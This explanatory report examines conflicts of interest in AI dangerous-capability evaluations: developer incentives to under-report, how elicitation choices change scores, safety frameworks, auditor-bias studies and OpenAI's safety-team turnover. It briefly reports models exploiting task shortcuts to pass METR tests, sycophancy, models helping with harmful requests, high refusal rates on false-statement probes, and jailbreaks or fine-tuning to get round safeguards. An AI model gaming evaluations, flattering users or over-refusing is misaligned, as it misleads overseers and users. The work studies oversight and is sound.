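# Conflicts of interest in AI safety evaluation: internal teams and developer-chosen evaluators

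## What the evaluations decide and what a bad result costs

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and choose which outsiders may also test them. The results influence whether and when a model goes on sale, and with what restrictions, so a developer has a financial stake in the safety tests it runs or arranges. This is a conflict of interest, because the developer owes others an accurate judgement but could gain from an inaccurate one. Accountants, credit-rating agencies and aircraft certifiers have similar conflicts, which researchers have studied for much longer.

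The worry is under-reporting, which means stating less danger than the evidence supports. It can result from weak testing, a favourable reading of ambiguous results or omissions, and it need not be deliberate.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or automated AI research. Testers might give a model software with a known flaw and see whether it exploits the flaw. Success shows that the model can do this, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different tester with better tools might have got it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

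Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and repeated attempts. It can greatly change a result. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, which was tested on exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of them. Another group then built better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, and the same model exploited 71% when given one attempt and all of them when given several.

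So a tester who would prefer a reassuring answer can get one by stopping the test early, without falsifying anything, and readers of the published score often won't be able to tell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

### How a result becomes a decision

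The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

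OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August, it announced that preliminary internal tests of an upcoming model, Astra, could not rule out Critical capability. It paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's August response is more telling than its September conclusion because the company acted on the cautious reading of evidence that was still ambiguous.

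Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has tied evaluation results to consequences less strictly over time. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough from the threshold or the required safeguards were ready. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies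 would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay in one case, when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in part because of automated research.

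At OpenAI and Anthropic, people responsible for revenue also judge what the safety evidence means, and no test score decides the outcome by itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and a separate trust when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

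### Who does the testing

An internal evaluation team is usually best placed to find dangers in a model, but its members work for the developer, which would suffer if they found one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers may be able to work on versions without safety training, or to fine-tune a model specifically for a dangerous task, which most attackers can't do.

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Some are non-profits, such as METR and Transluce. Others are commercial firms, such as Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the inner workings of models. Governments also have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research in November 2026.

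An outside evaluator may still depend on the developer. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They want standard terms to keep companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Under its own policy, Anthropic should avoid outside reviewers that rely wholly on AI developers like itself for their income, standing and prospects.

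### What a bad result costs

The most obvious effect of a bad result is delay, which can now interrupt training as well as a launch. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November it had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

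When one company pauses work, its rivals can continue. OpenAI described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI had a reason to stress this disadvantage, because it was campaigning at the time for common standards that would keep careful companies from falling behind. Still, there is little doubt that pausing sets a company back relative to its rivals. Anthropic accepted a similar disadvantage when it delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said it made independently of any security incident.

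Developers can also lose revenue, and the loss continues after launch because safeguards can make a product worse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour and slow, pause or stop a customer's task, including long-running work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but for businesses using the API, the task stops.

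The effect on reputation is harder to estimate. When OpenAI announced its August pause and a rewrite of its framework, eWeek reported it as an admission that the company's safety rulebook was outdated. A company that had found less, or published less, would have avoided that coverage. But a developer that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling buyers that the model is very capable, and some of them will want it more.

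### What pushes the other way

Hiding a result is risky mostly because it may be exposed. An outside researcher may discover the ability after release, an employee may talk, or the model may do something that makes the ability plain. Anthropic's policy makes concealment harder. The company promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, to take anonymous complaints of non-compliance, and to protect the people who make them from retaliation. It also rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

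Legal liability makes getting caught worse for a company, because what it writes about its own testing now bears on its legal duties. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have since built on them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

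Customers also have reasons to care. Brundage and colleagues list users, investors and insurers among those who need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist, and argue that justified trust would make people more willing to adopt AI in high-stakes work. On that view, a developer benefits commercially from reporting bad results honestly, because buyers then have reason to believe the good results it reports later.

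Finally, many people who work on safety believe it matters. They may refuse to sign off on a weak test, argue with their managers or resign. How much that achieves depends on who makes the final decision. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes a discouraging precedent from accounting. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's top management overruled the group's recommendations on the Enron account.

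### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows the trade-off between reporting a bad result and hiding it. Suppose a developer learns shortly before a launch that its new model has crossed a threshold. If it reports the result, the launch slips by 8 weeks at a cost of $50 million a week, and the extra safeguards cost another $50 million, for a total of $450 million. If it hides the result, it launches on time and loses nothing unless the truth comes out, in which case fines, lawsuits and departing customers cost it $2 billion.

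Write *p* for the chance of exposure. Hiding then costs *p* × $2 billion on average, and the two options cost the same when

*p* = 450 ÷ 2,000 = 0.225.

Under-reporting a bad result costs the company less on average than reporting it, unless the chance of exposure exceeds 22.5%. At a 10% chance, under-reporting costs an average of $200 million, which is $250 million less than reporting. At 30%, it costs an average of $600 million, which is $150 million more than reporting.

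The break-even chance of exposure depends on the assumptions. If exposure also forced the company to go through the delay and buy the safeguards, the loss would be $2.45 billion and the break-even chance about 18%. If the delay lasted 2 weeks instead of 8, reporting would cost $150 million and would be the cheaper choice at any chance of exposure above 7.5%. A regulator can therefore strengthen the incentive to report by making caution cheaper, as well as by making exposure more likely or more costly. Common standards of the kind OpenAI proposed would reduce the weekly cost of delay, because fewer customers would leave for a rival if every developer had to wait in the same circumstances.

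The company also influences *p* by deciding how many employees see a result, which outsiders get access, and how much detail goes into the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model, which includes its safety test results. The delay begins now, while exposure may be years away. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues doubt that distant and uncertain penalties can outweigh immediate rewards, even for firms with a real interest in their reputation.

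The developer's calculation leaves out harm to other people. The $2 billion is what the developer would lose, which may have little to do with what anyone else would lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hidden ability has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that does $100 billion of damage to strangers. The expected harm is $1 billion, more than twice the cost of reporting, but the developer's break-even point is still 22.5%. Liability law can make the developer count some of that harm, but only if victims can trace the damage to the model and the developer can pay.

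The decision also depends on individual employees, whose incentives can differ from the company's. Consider an employee on the evaluation team who owns one ten-thousandth of the company, and suppose that the company's losses pass through to its shares in full. Reporting costs her $45,000 and exposure would cost her $200,000, so her equity alone gives the same 22.5%. If she can sell her shares before anything comes out, her equity gives her more reason to stay quiet. Her salary and career may also depend on managers who want the launch and whom she sees every day. But her name may be on the report, and if the truth emerges later, that could end her career while the company recovers. She also has a conscience, so she may take the harm to strangers into account. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues similarly argue that a large auditing firm may be able to withstand the loss of any one client, but the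 career of the partner in charge of that client's account may not survive it.

### Bias without dishonesty

In the example, under-reporting is a choice, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that in auditing it usually isn't. Their 2006 article, which is theoretical and reports no new experiment, describes "moral seduction", in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that most professionals never notice them. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence that supports it and look harder for faults in evidence that doesn't. Small concessions also commit them to larger ones. For example, an auditor might let a borderline practice pass one year, overlook something slightly worse the next year to avoid contradicting himself, and be helping with a cover-up by the fourth.

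Three of the four researchers later tested part of this. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it. All of them judged whether the company's accounts complied with the rules. Those working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time and those working for the investor 21% of the time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

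Eight percentage points is a modest gap, and it came from a single line of instructions about an imaginary client. The auditors also had some reason to be careful about bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction. A real client relationship could well have a larger effect. But the cases had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether one group was too lenient or the other too strict. The investor's group also had to consider whether the company was a good investment, which may have made them more critical for reasons unrelated to loyalty. The experiment did not support the 2006 article's idea that people accept someone else's biased proposal more readily than they make one themselves, since it made no difference whether the auditors worked out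 their own figures before or after judging the company's.

Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, examined what participants privately believed. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers confidentially estimated the company's value for the experimenter. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors ($14 million), so they had a reason to be accurate and none to please the client. In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers still estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers guessed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' value.

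These private estimates did not differ significantly between advisers paid a flat fee, advisers paid a share of the client's gains and advisers who had the prospect of future business from the client. In the other experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and the gap between the two sides appeared again whether or not adviser and client had met. When asked to bet on their accuracy, 57% of those advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, and 25% were.

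If the same holds for people who test AI models, paying them a fixed salary or fee will not be enough to make them neutral. But the experiments may have missed an effect of pay. Each had only 56 advisers, about nine for each combination of role and pay, and they were playing for a few dollars, whereas an employee's shares in an AI company may be worth a fortune. The advisers may also have stuck to their earlier public positions just to appear consistent.

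Nobody in the three experiments risked punishment, and some accounting scholars argue that the threat of lawsuits keeps real auditors honest. The researchers acknowledge this difference but see no reason to expect the pressures for and against accuracy to cancel out. Studies of actual audits have reached conflicting conclusions about whether large consulting fees bias auditors.

A later experiment used highly experienced German auditors and varied how openly the client pressed for a favourable outcome. Pressure from the client and from the auditor's own firm both had an effect, according to the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada. Newswise reported that the researchers found much the same behaviour when they re-analysed a 2003 experiment on American auditors. One of the researchers, Salterio, noted that the effect appeared even with no money at stake, and expected it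 to be stronger when money was involved.

None of these participants was testing an AI model, so applying the results to AI evaluation is an inference. But the auditors' cases depended on evidence that could be read in more than one way, and AI evaluation produces such evidence too. When a model fails a hacking task, someone has to decide whether it lacks the ability or the test was too weak to bring it out. A team that hopes for a launch may rerun a test after an alarming result to look for a mistake, but accept a reassuring result the first time, with every member convinced that they are being careful.

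## How developers report their own capability tests

Before a developer publishes the result of a dangerous-capability test, its staff decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, whether to test the safety-trained version, which people to compare it with and what score would worry them. Reasonable testers can disagree about most of these choices. But a test shows only the minimum a model can do, so most shortcuts make the model look safer.

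### Attempts and budgets

Suppose a model faces a large set of hacking tasks and has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt, independently of its other attempts. With one attempt per task, it solves about 10% of them. If testers allow *n* attempts and count a task as solved when any of them works, the share it solves is

1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 65% for 10 attempts and 96% for 30. A system card could truthfully report any of these figures for the same model.

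The most relevant score depends on the threat. For a criminal who can practise on a copy of the target software and see when an attack has worked, it is the score over many attempts. The one-attempt score matters more if a first failure would set off an alarm, or if the user is a novice who can't tell good laboratory instructions from bad ones.

The formula also assumes that the model can solve every task given enough attempts. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 10% whether it gets one attempt or a hundred. Testers therefore can't calculate the ten-attempt score from the one-attempt score and have to run the extra attempts.

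A string of failures on a single task is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. Even a model with a 26% chance will do so about 5% of the time.

Developers have differed widely in how many attempts they give a model at each task. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven developers had disclosed by July 2025. For hacking exercises known as capture-the-flag challenges, Anthropic reported results over 30 attempts and OpenAI over 12. The model in the example would score 96% by Anthropic's method and 72% by OpenAI's. OpenAI often counted only one attempt on tests of whether a model could improve itself. The institute found no information about attempts or tools from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu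 AI.

The computing budget has a similar effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and recommends that testers describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where testers can measure success over repeated attempts. If each attempt in the example cost $20, a success would cost $200 on average, which most criminals could afford.

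### Two scores that rose on retesting

The best-known critique of these reports is Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did too little to elicit their models' full capabilities, and rarely explained how results that seemed to show strong capabilities could indicate safety. He said he had cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation because the companies had published too little for a systematic analysis.

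One example came from RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that METR created, each of which takes a skilled person several hours. In Anthropic's own tests on part of RE-Bench, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24. In METR's tests, Claude 3.6 Sonnet had scored 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman wanted to know why they differed so much.

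Google DeepMind used RE-Bench too. The scoring formula is

(*y* − *s*) ÷ (*r* − *s*),

where *y* is the model's result, *s* is the result of a poor solution that the model receives at the start, and *r* is the result of a good solution by the task's author. If the poor solution earns 20 points, the good one 60 and the model 49, the model's score is about 0.73.

According to Stein-Perlman, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on single attempts, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. The corrected version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73, with a note that Google had recalculated the results using METR's methodology. The corrected card keeps Google's original conclusion that the model is far from matching human performance, and puts its average at roughly 10–30% of expert level.

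Both figures can be accurate if most attempts are poor and a few are good. But a company that used the model for research could run it many times and keep the best result, so the higher score is a better guide to what the model could contribute.

A fuller technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), explains the method. Google allowed 32 hours per task, divided into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. It repeatedly drew samples of 43 or 16 runs from a larger pool and generally took the best score in each sample. Google left out two of the seven tasks because they required internet access, which it disallowed for security reasons. The model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions.

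Even so, the model stayed below Google's alert threshold, the score at which Google begins preparing for a dangerous capability, because Google had set that threshold above human performance. Google expected AI to match people especially early on short tasks that need little background knowledge. The argument is sensible because a model could do well on such tasks and still be unable to run a research programme. But Google describes the threshold as "a specific average score over all challenges" without giving the number, so an outsider can't tell how close the model came.

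The other well-known rescoring involved hacking tests that Meta published in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024). Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. In their test, they gave a model the full source code of a program and required a single answer in a fixed format, with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research group Project Zero, thought this unrealistically difficult, because human researchers try something, look at the result and try again. They let models reason at length, run code, use a debugger and check their own answers.

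Meta's tests included the ones in Barnett and Thiergart's example, on which GPT-4 Turbo's score for exploiting buffer overflows started at 5%, or 0.05 out of 1. Glazunov and Brand separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of better tools:

| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow tests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt, rerun | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
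| With reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra attempts without tools raised the score only modestly. Every success with Meta's prompt was partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score with that prompt to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts the model had. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with tools and 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 after they added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

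Stronger elicitation can also overstate a model's capability. On a harder group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 over 20 attempts, but some of the programs contained an unintended, easy way to cause a crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

They still thought models had to improve substantially before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work, and Stein-Perlman agrees that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's broad conclusion was therefore about right for 2024, although its test was too weak to support it.

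### What counts as ruling a danger out

Stein-Perlman's other complaint, which better scores would not have settled, was about how developers interpreted their results. In 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests of its o3 model, which came close to the maximum useful score on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but it didn't explain what kept the model below the threshold. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for biological weapons, but mostly didn't identify the tests that led to this conclusion. For an earlier model, it had described one biology benchmark as no longer valid for ruling out danger. It dropped that caveat for Claude 4 and simply reported that its models scored below the threshold.

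The difficulty is partly in the tests themselves. Google reasons that a model that can't answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology is less likely to help cause severe harm. But this knowledge is necessary for causing such harm, not sufficient, so once models answer most of the questions correctly, the test no longer gives reassurance but doesn't show that they are dangerous either.

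Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that models soon scored too high on them for the results to be informative. Decisions about safeguards then depend more on the judgement of the developer's staff, which can favour caution. Anthropic, for example, activated stricter safeguards despite this uncertainty, a decision Epoch AI considered largely justified.

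### Results with and without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block such requests. If a model refuses during a test, it may score low on a task it could have done. Testers can avoid this by using a helpful-only model, a version its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing.

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) that developers should publish results for both the unrestricted and released versions of a model. They say the unrestricted version's results show roughly what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards, while the released version's results show how well the safeguards work. An attacker might get round them with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats refusals),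 by fine-tuning the model or by stealing it.

Different combinations of the two results support different decisions. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release, even for anyone to download. If it lacks the abilities but complies with the requests, it may be safe for now, but its developer needs better safeguards before building something stronger. A model that has the abilities but reliably refuses may be suitable for sale through a controlled service, provided the developer protects it from theft and restricts fine-tuning. If it has the abilities and complies, the developer shouldn't deploy it in any form without stronger safeguards.

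Bowen and colleagues found that most companies had not fully reported test results for versions of their models both with and without safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place, although customers of its cloud service could remove them by fine-tuning the model on any data they chose. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused. Meta had described some of its hacking tests as being "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. OpenAI did best, with detailed results for both versions of its o1 model.

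*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) illustrates its argument with tests of four public models. On multiple-choice chemistry questions, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and each of the others with less than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have put o1 and GPT-4o in the same category, and the refusal test alone would have put o1 with the two less knowledgeable models.

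The demonstration is limited because FAR.AI had no access to unrestricted models, chose its cut-off scores arbitrarily and used exam questions as a stand-in for the ability to make a weapon. Publishing detailed results can create security risks, so Bowen and colleagues would accept a public statement of which thresholds a model had crossed, with the methods and full results going to government agencies.

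A determined attacker might go beyond removing a model's refusals and fine-tune it for a dangerous task. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested helpful-only models, which have their refusals removed, in 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found no mention of either company doing this kind of fine-tuning.

### System cards in 2026

By 2026, the leading developers were more open about some of this. In July, Anthropic published results for two versions of Claude Opus 5 on a test of their ability to run online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one autonomously, and the fully trained version refused. Anthropic again used a helpful-only version in September for its influence test of Claude Mythos 5.1.

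In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, reasoning that the model still made too many mistakes that are hard to catch. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic was not very confident in that conclusion and deployed heavy biological safeguards anyway.

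Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has given less weight to whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of its system cards. This makes it easier to report an uncertain result honestly, but it also gives the company more discretion, because outsiders can't check an overall judgement as easily as a score against a published limit.

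OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for hacking, and its *Safety overview* (2026) lists this first among the most important facts about the safety of the launch. The model's system card (OpenAI, 2026) has a dated log of changes. On 22 September, almost three weeks after release, OpenAI recorded that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Readers on launch day had only the older results, but they can learn of the update from the log.

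Developers' reports still had some gaps. In its November 2025 *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google called both its threshold for harmful manipulation and its assessment of the model "exploratory". A commenter on Zvi's blog objected that Google hadn't named the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3, so nobody could ask them to confirm Google's account.

### Low scores without a motive

A weak test does not show that the tester wanted a low score. Meta's test made OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo look nearly incapable of exploiting memory bugs. Meta also tested its own models and might have welcomed evidence that language models in general were poor hackers, but it had no launch of GPT-4 Turbo to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute has no model to sell, yet its scores were still rising when it reached its largest budget.

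Ordinary constraints can explain many of the weaknesses in these tests. The release version of a model may be ready only shortly before launch, and long tests require computing power and people to review the results. OpenAI considers it impractical at present to build the best possible harness (the prompts, tools and control software around a model) for every combination of model and task. A small team with dozens of tests to run will do some of them badly. The science behind some tests, such as Google's assessment of manipulation, is also immature.

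Delays in publication can also have more than one explanation. Kahn and Nolan's Fortune article, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describes how Google published its report weeks after releasing the model and quotes a governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome". Google may not have finished its tests. But it also had a policy of publishing a detailed technical report only after a model family became generally available, so the delay doesn't prove that it was behind schedule or had something to hide.

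Evidence of a motive would be stronger if a developer tried harder to elicit a model's abilities when a high score helps sales than when it would cause trouble. Google's corrected card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contains one such contrast. For SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that customers follow, Google had the model make several attempts and choose among them. For the AI research test, Google at first counted only one attempt, according to Stein-Perlman. But most of the commercial benchmarks on the same card also used single attempts, and Google publicly corrected the safety score upwards, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to conceal it.

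The company influences how often low scores occur, even if nobody intends them. It sets the launch date and the size of the testing team, and it has less reason to recheck a reassuring result than an alarming one.

### Do developers test better than outsiders?

Developers can reply that they know their own models best, and there is evidence for this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as an interaction grows longer. An outside tester who didn't know this would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on elicitation and asks those measuring capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its coding agent.

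But part of the developers' advantage comes from their own decisions about access. Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards in place, possibly because they couldn't get the unrestricted versions. *Gemini 2.5* reports that outside groups had several weeks with an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and could turn off its safety filters, but that they couldn't examine its inner workings and never tested the final version.

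Outsiders have sometimes got better results from a model than its developer did. METR's score for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, for example, was more than twice Anthropic's. Project Zero also found abilities in GPT-4 Turbo that Meta had missed, although neither had built the model. Expertise in the task may matter as much as familiarity with the model.

Outside testers can also correct a score downwards. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and METR's estimate without those successes was about 6 hours.

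### When rivals test each other

A competitor has the expertise to test a model and no financial interest in its launch. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the filters that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their findings on the same day in August. They mainly tested for tendencies such as helping with harmful requests or deceiving people, and did much less testing of the abilities that capability thresholds cover.

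Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported for Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful projects, including planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. All the models except o3, including Anthropic's, showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

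OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude 4 models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published some results that favoured the other company. That counts against simple favouritism, but each company's own tools still played a large role in its tests. Anthropic used Claude to create and score the test conversations, although in nearly all cases the scoring model couldn't see which model it was judging. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions reused attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's own models. OpenAI acknowledged that this made Claude's good result less surprising, because Claude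 could have other weaknesses that these attacks didn't test.

A rival may gain customers by finding faults, so it has less reason than the developer to be lenient. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, auditors working for an outside investor were similarly less willing to approve the accounts than auditors working for the company. But a mutual test gives each side a reason for restraint, because a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of misunderstandings, which also let each company object. Both would also suffer if the public concluded that advanced AI models in general were unsafe.

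Neither company had a launch that depended on this exercise, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the findings appeared. Testing before release would give a rival early access to the product and a commercial interest in delaying it. The developer would then have grounds to dispute an alarming result, even a correct one.

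## OpenAI's internal safety teams, 2023 to 2026

A developer's staff usually test a model before any rival or outside evaluator, and they work for the people who want to sell it. OpenAI's testers are easier to track over time than most because OpenAI has published rules on who can overrule them, and journalists have reported many of the changes to their teams.

### The Preparedness team

In its statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Preparedness, to research and monitor catastrophic risks from its models. That December, OpenAI (2023) published the first Preparedness Framework, which set up the Safety Advisory Group.

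Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI reassigned him to work on AI reasoning. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work in the new job, according to NBC Los Angeles. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment, its team for long-term risks. Jan Leike, one of that team's leaders, had resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

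Madry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, held the role for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, because management had taken him away from hands-on work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. A spokesperson said several teams now shared the preparedness work.

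OpenAI nevertheless hired another head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. By August he had moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves. None of the three led the team for a full year.

A new head has had less time to learn which tests are weak, and may find it harder to oppose a launch. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Madry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The turnover doesn't show that OpenAI moved anyone for delivering bad news, and Candela gave an ordinary reason for leaving.

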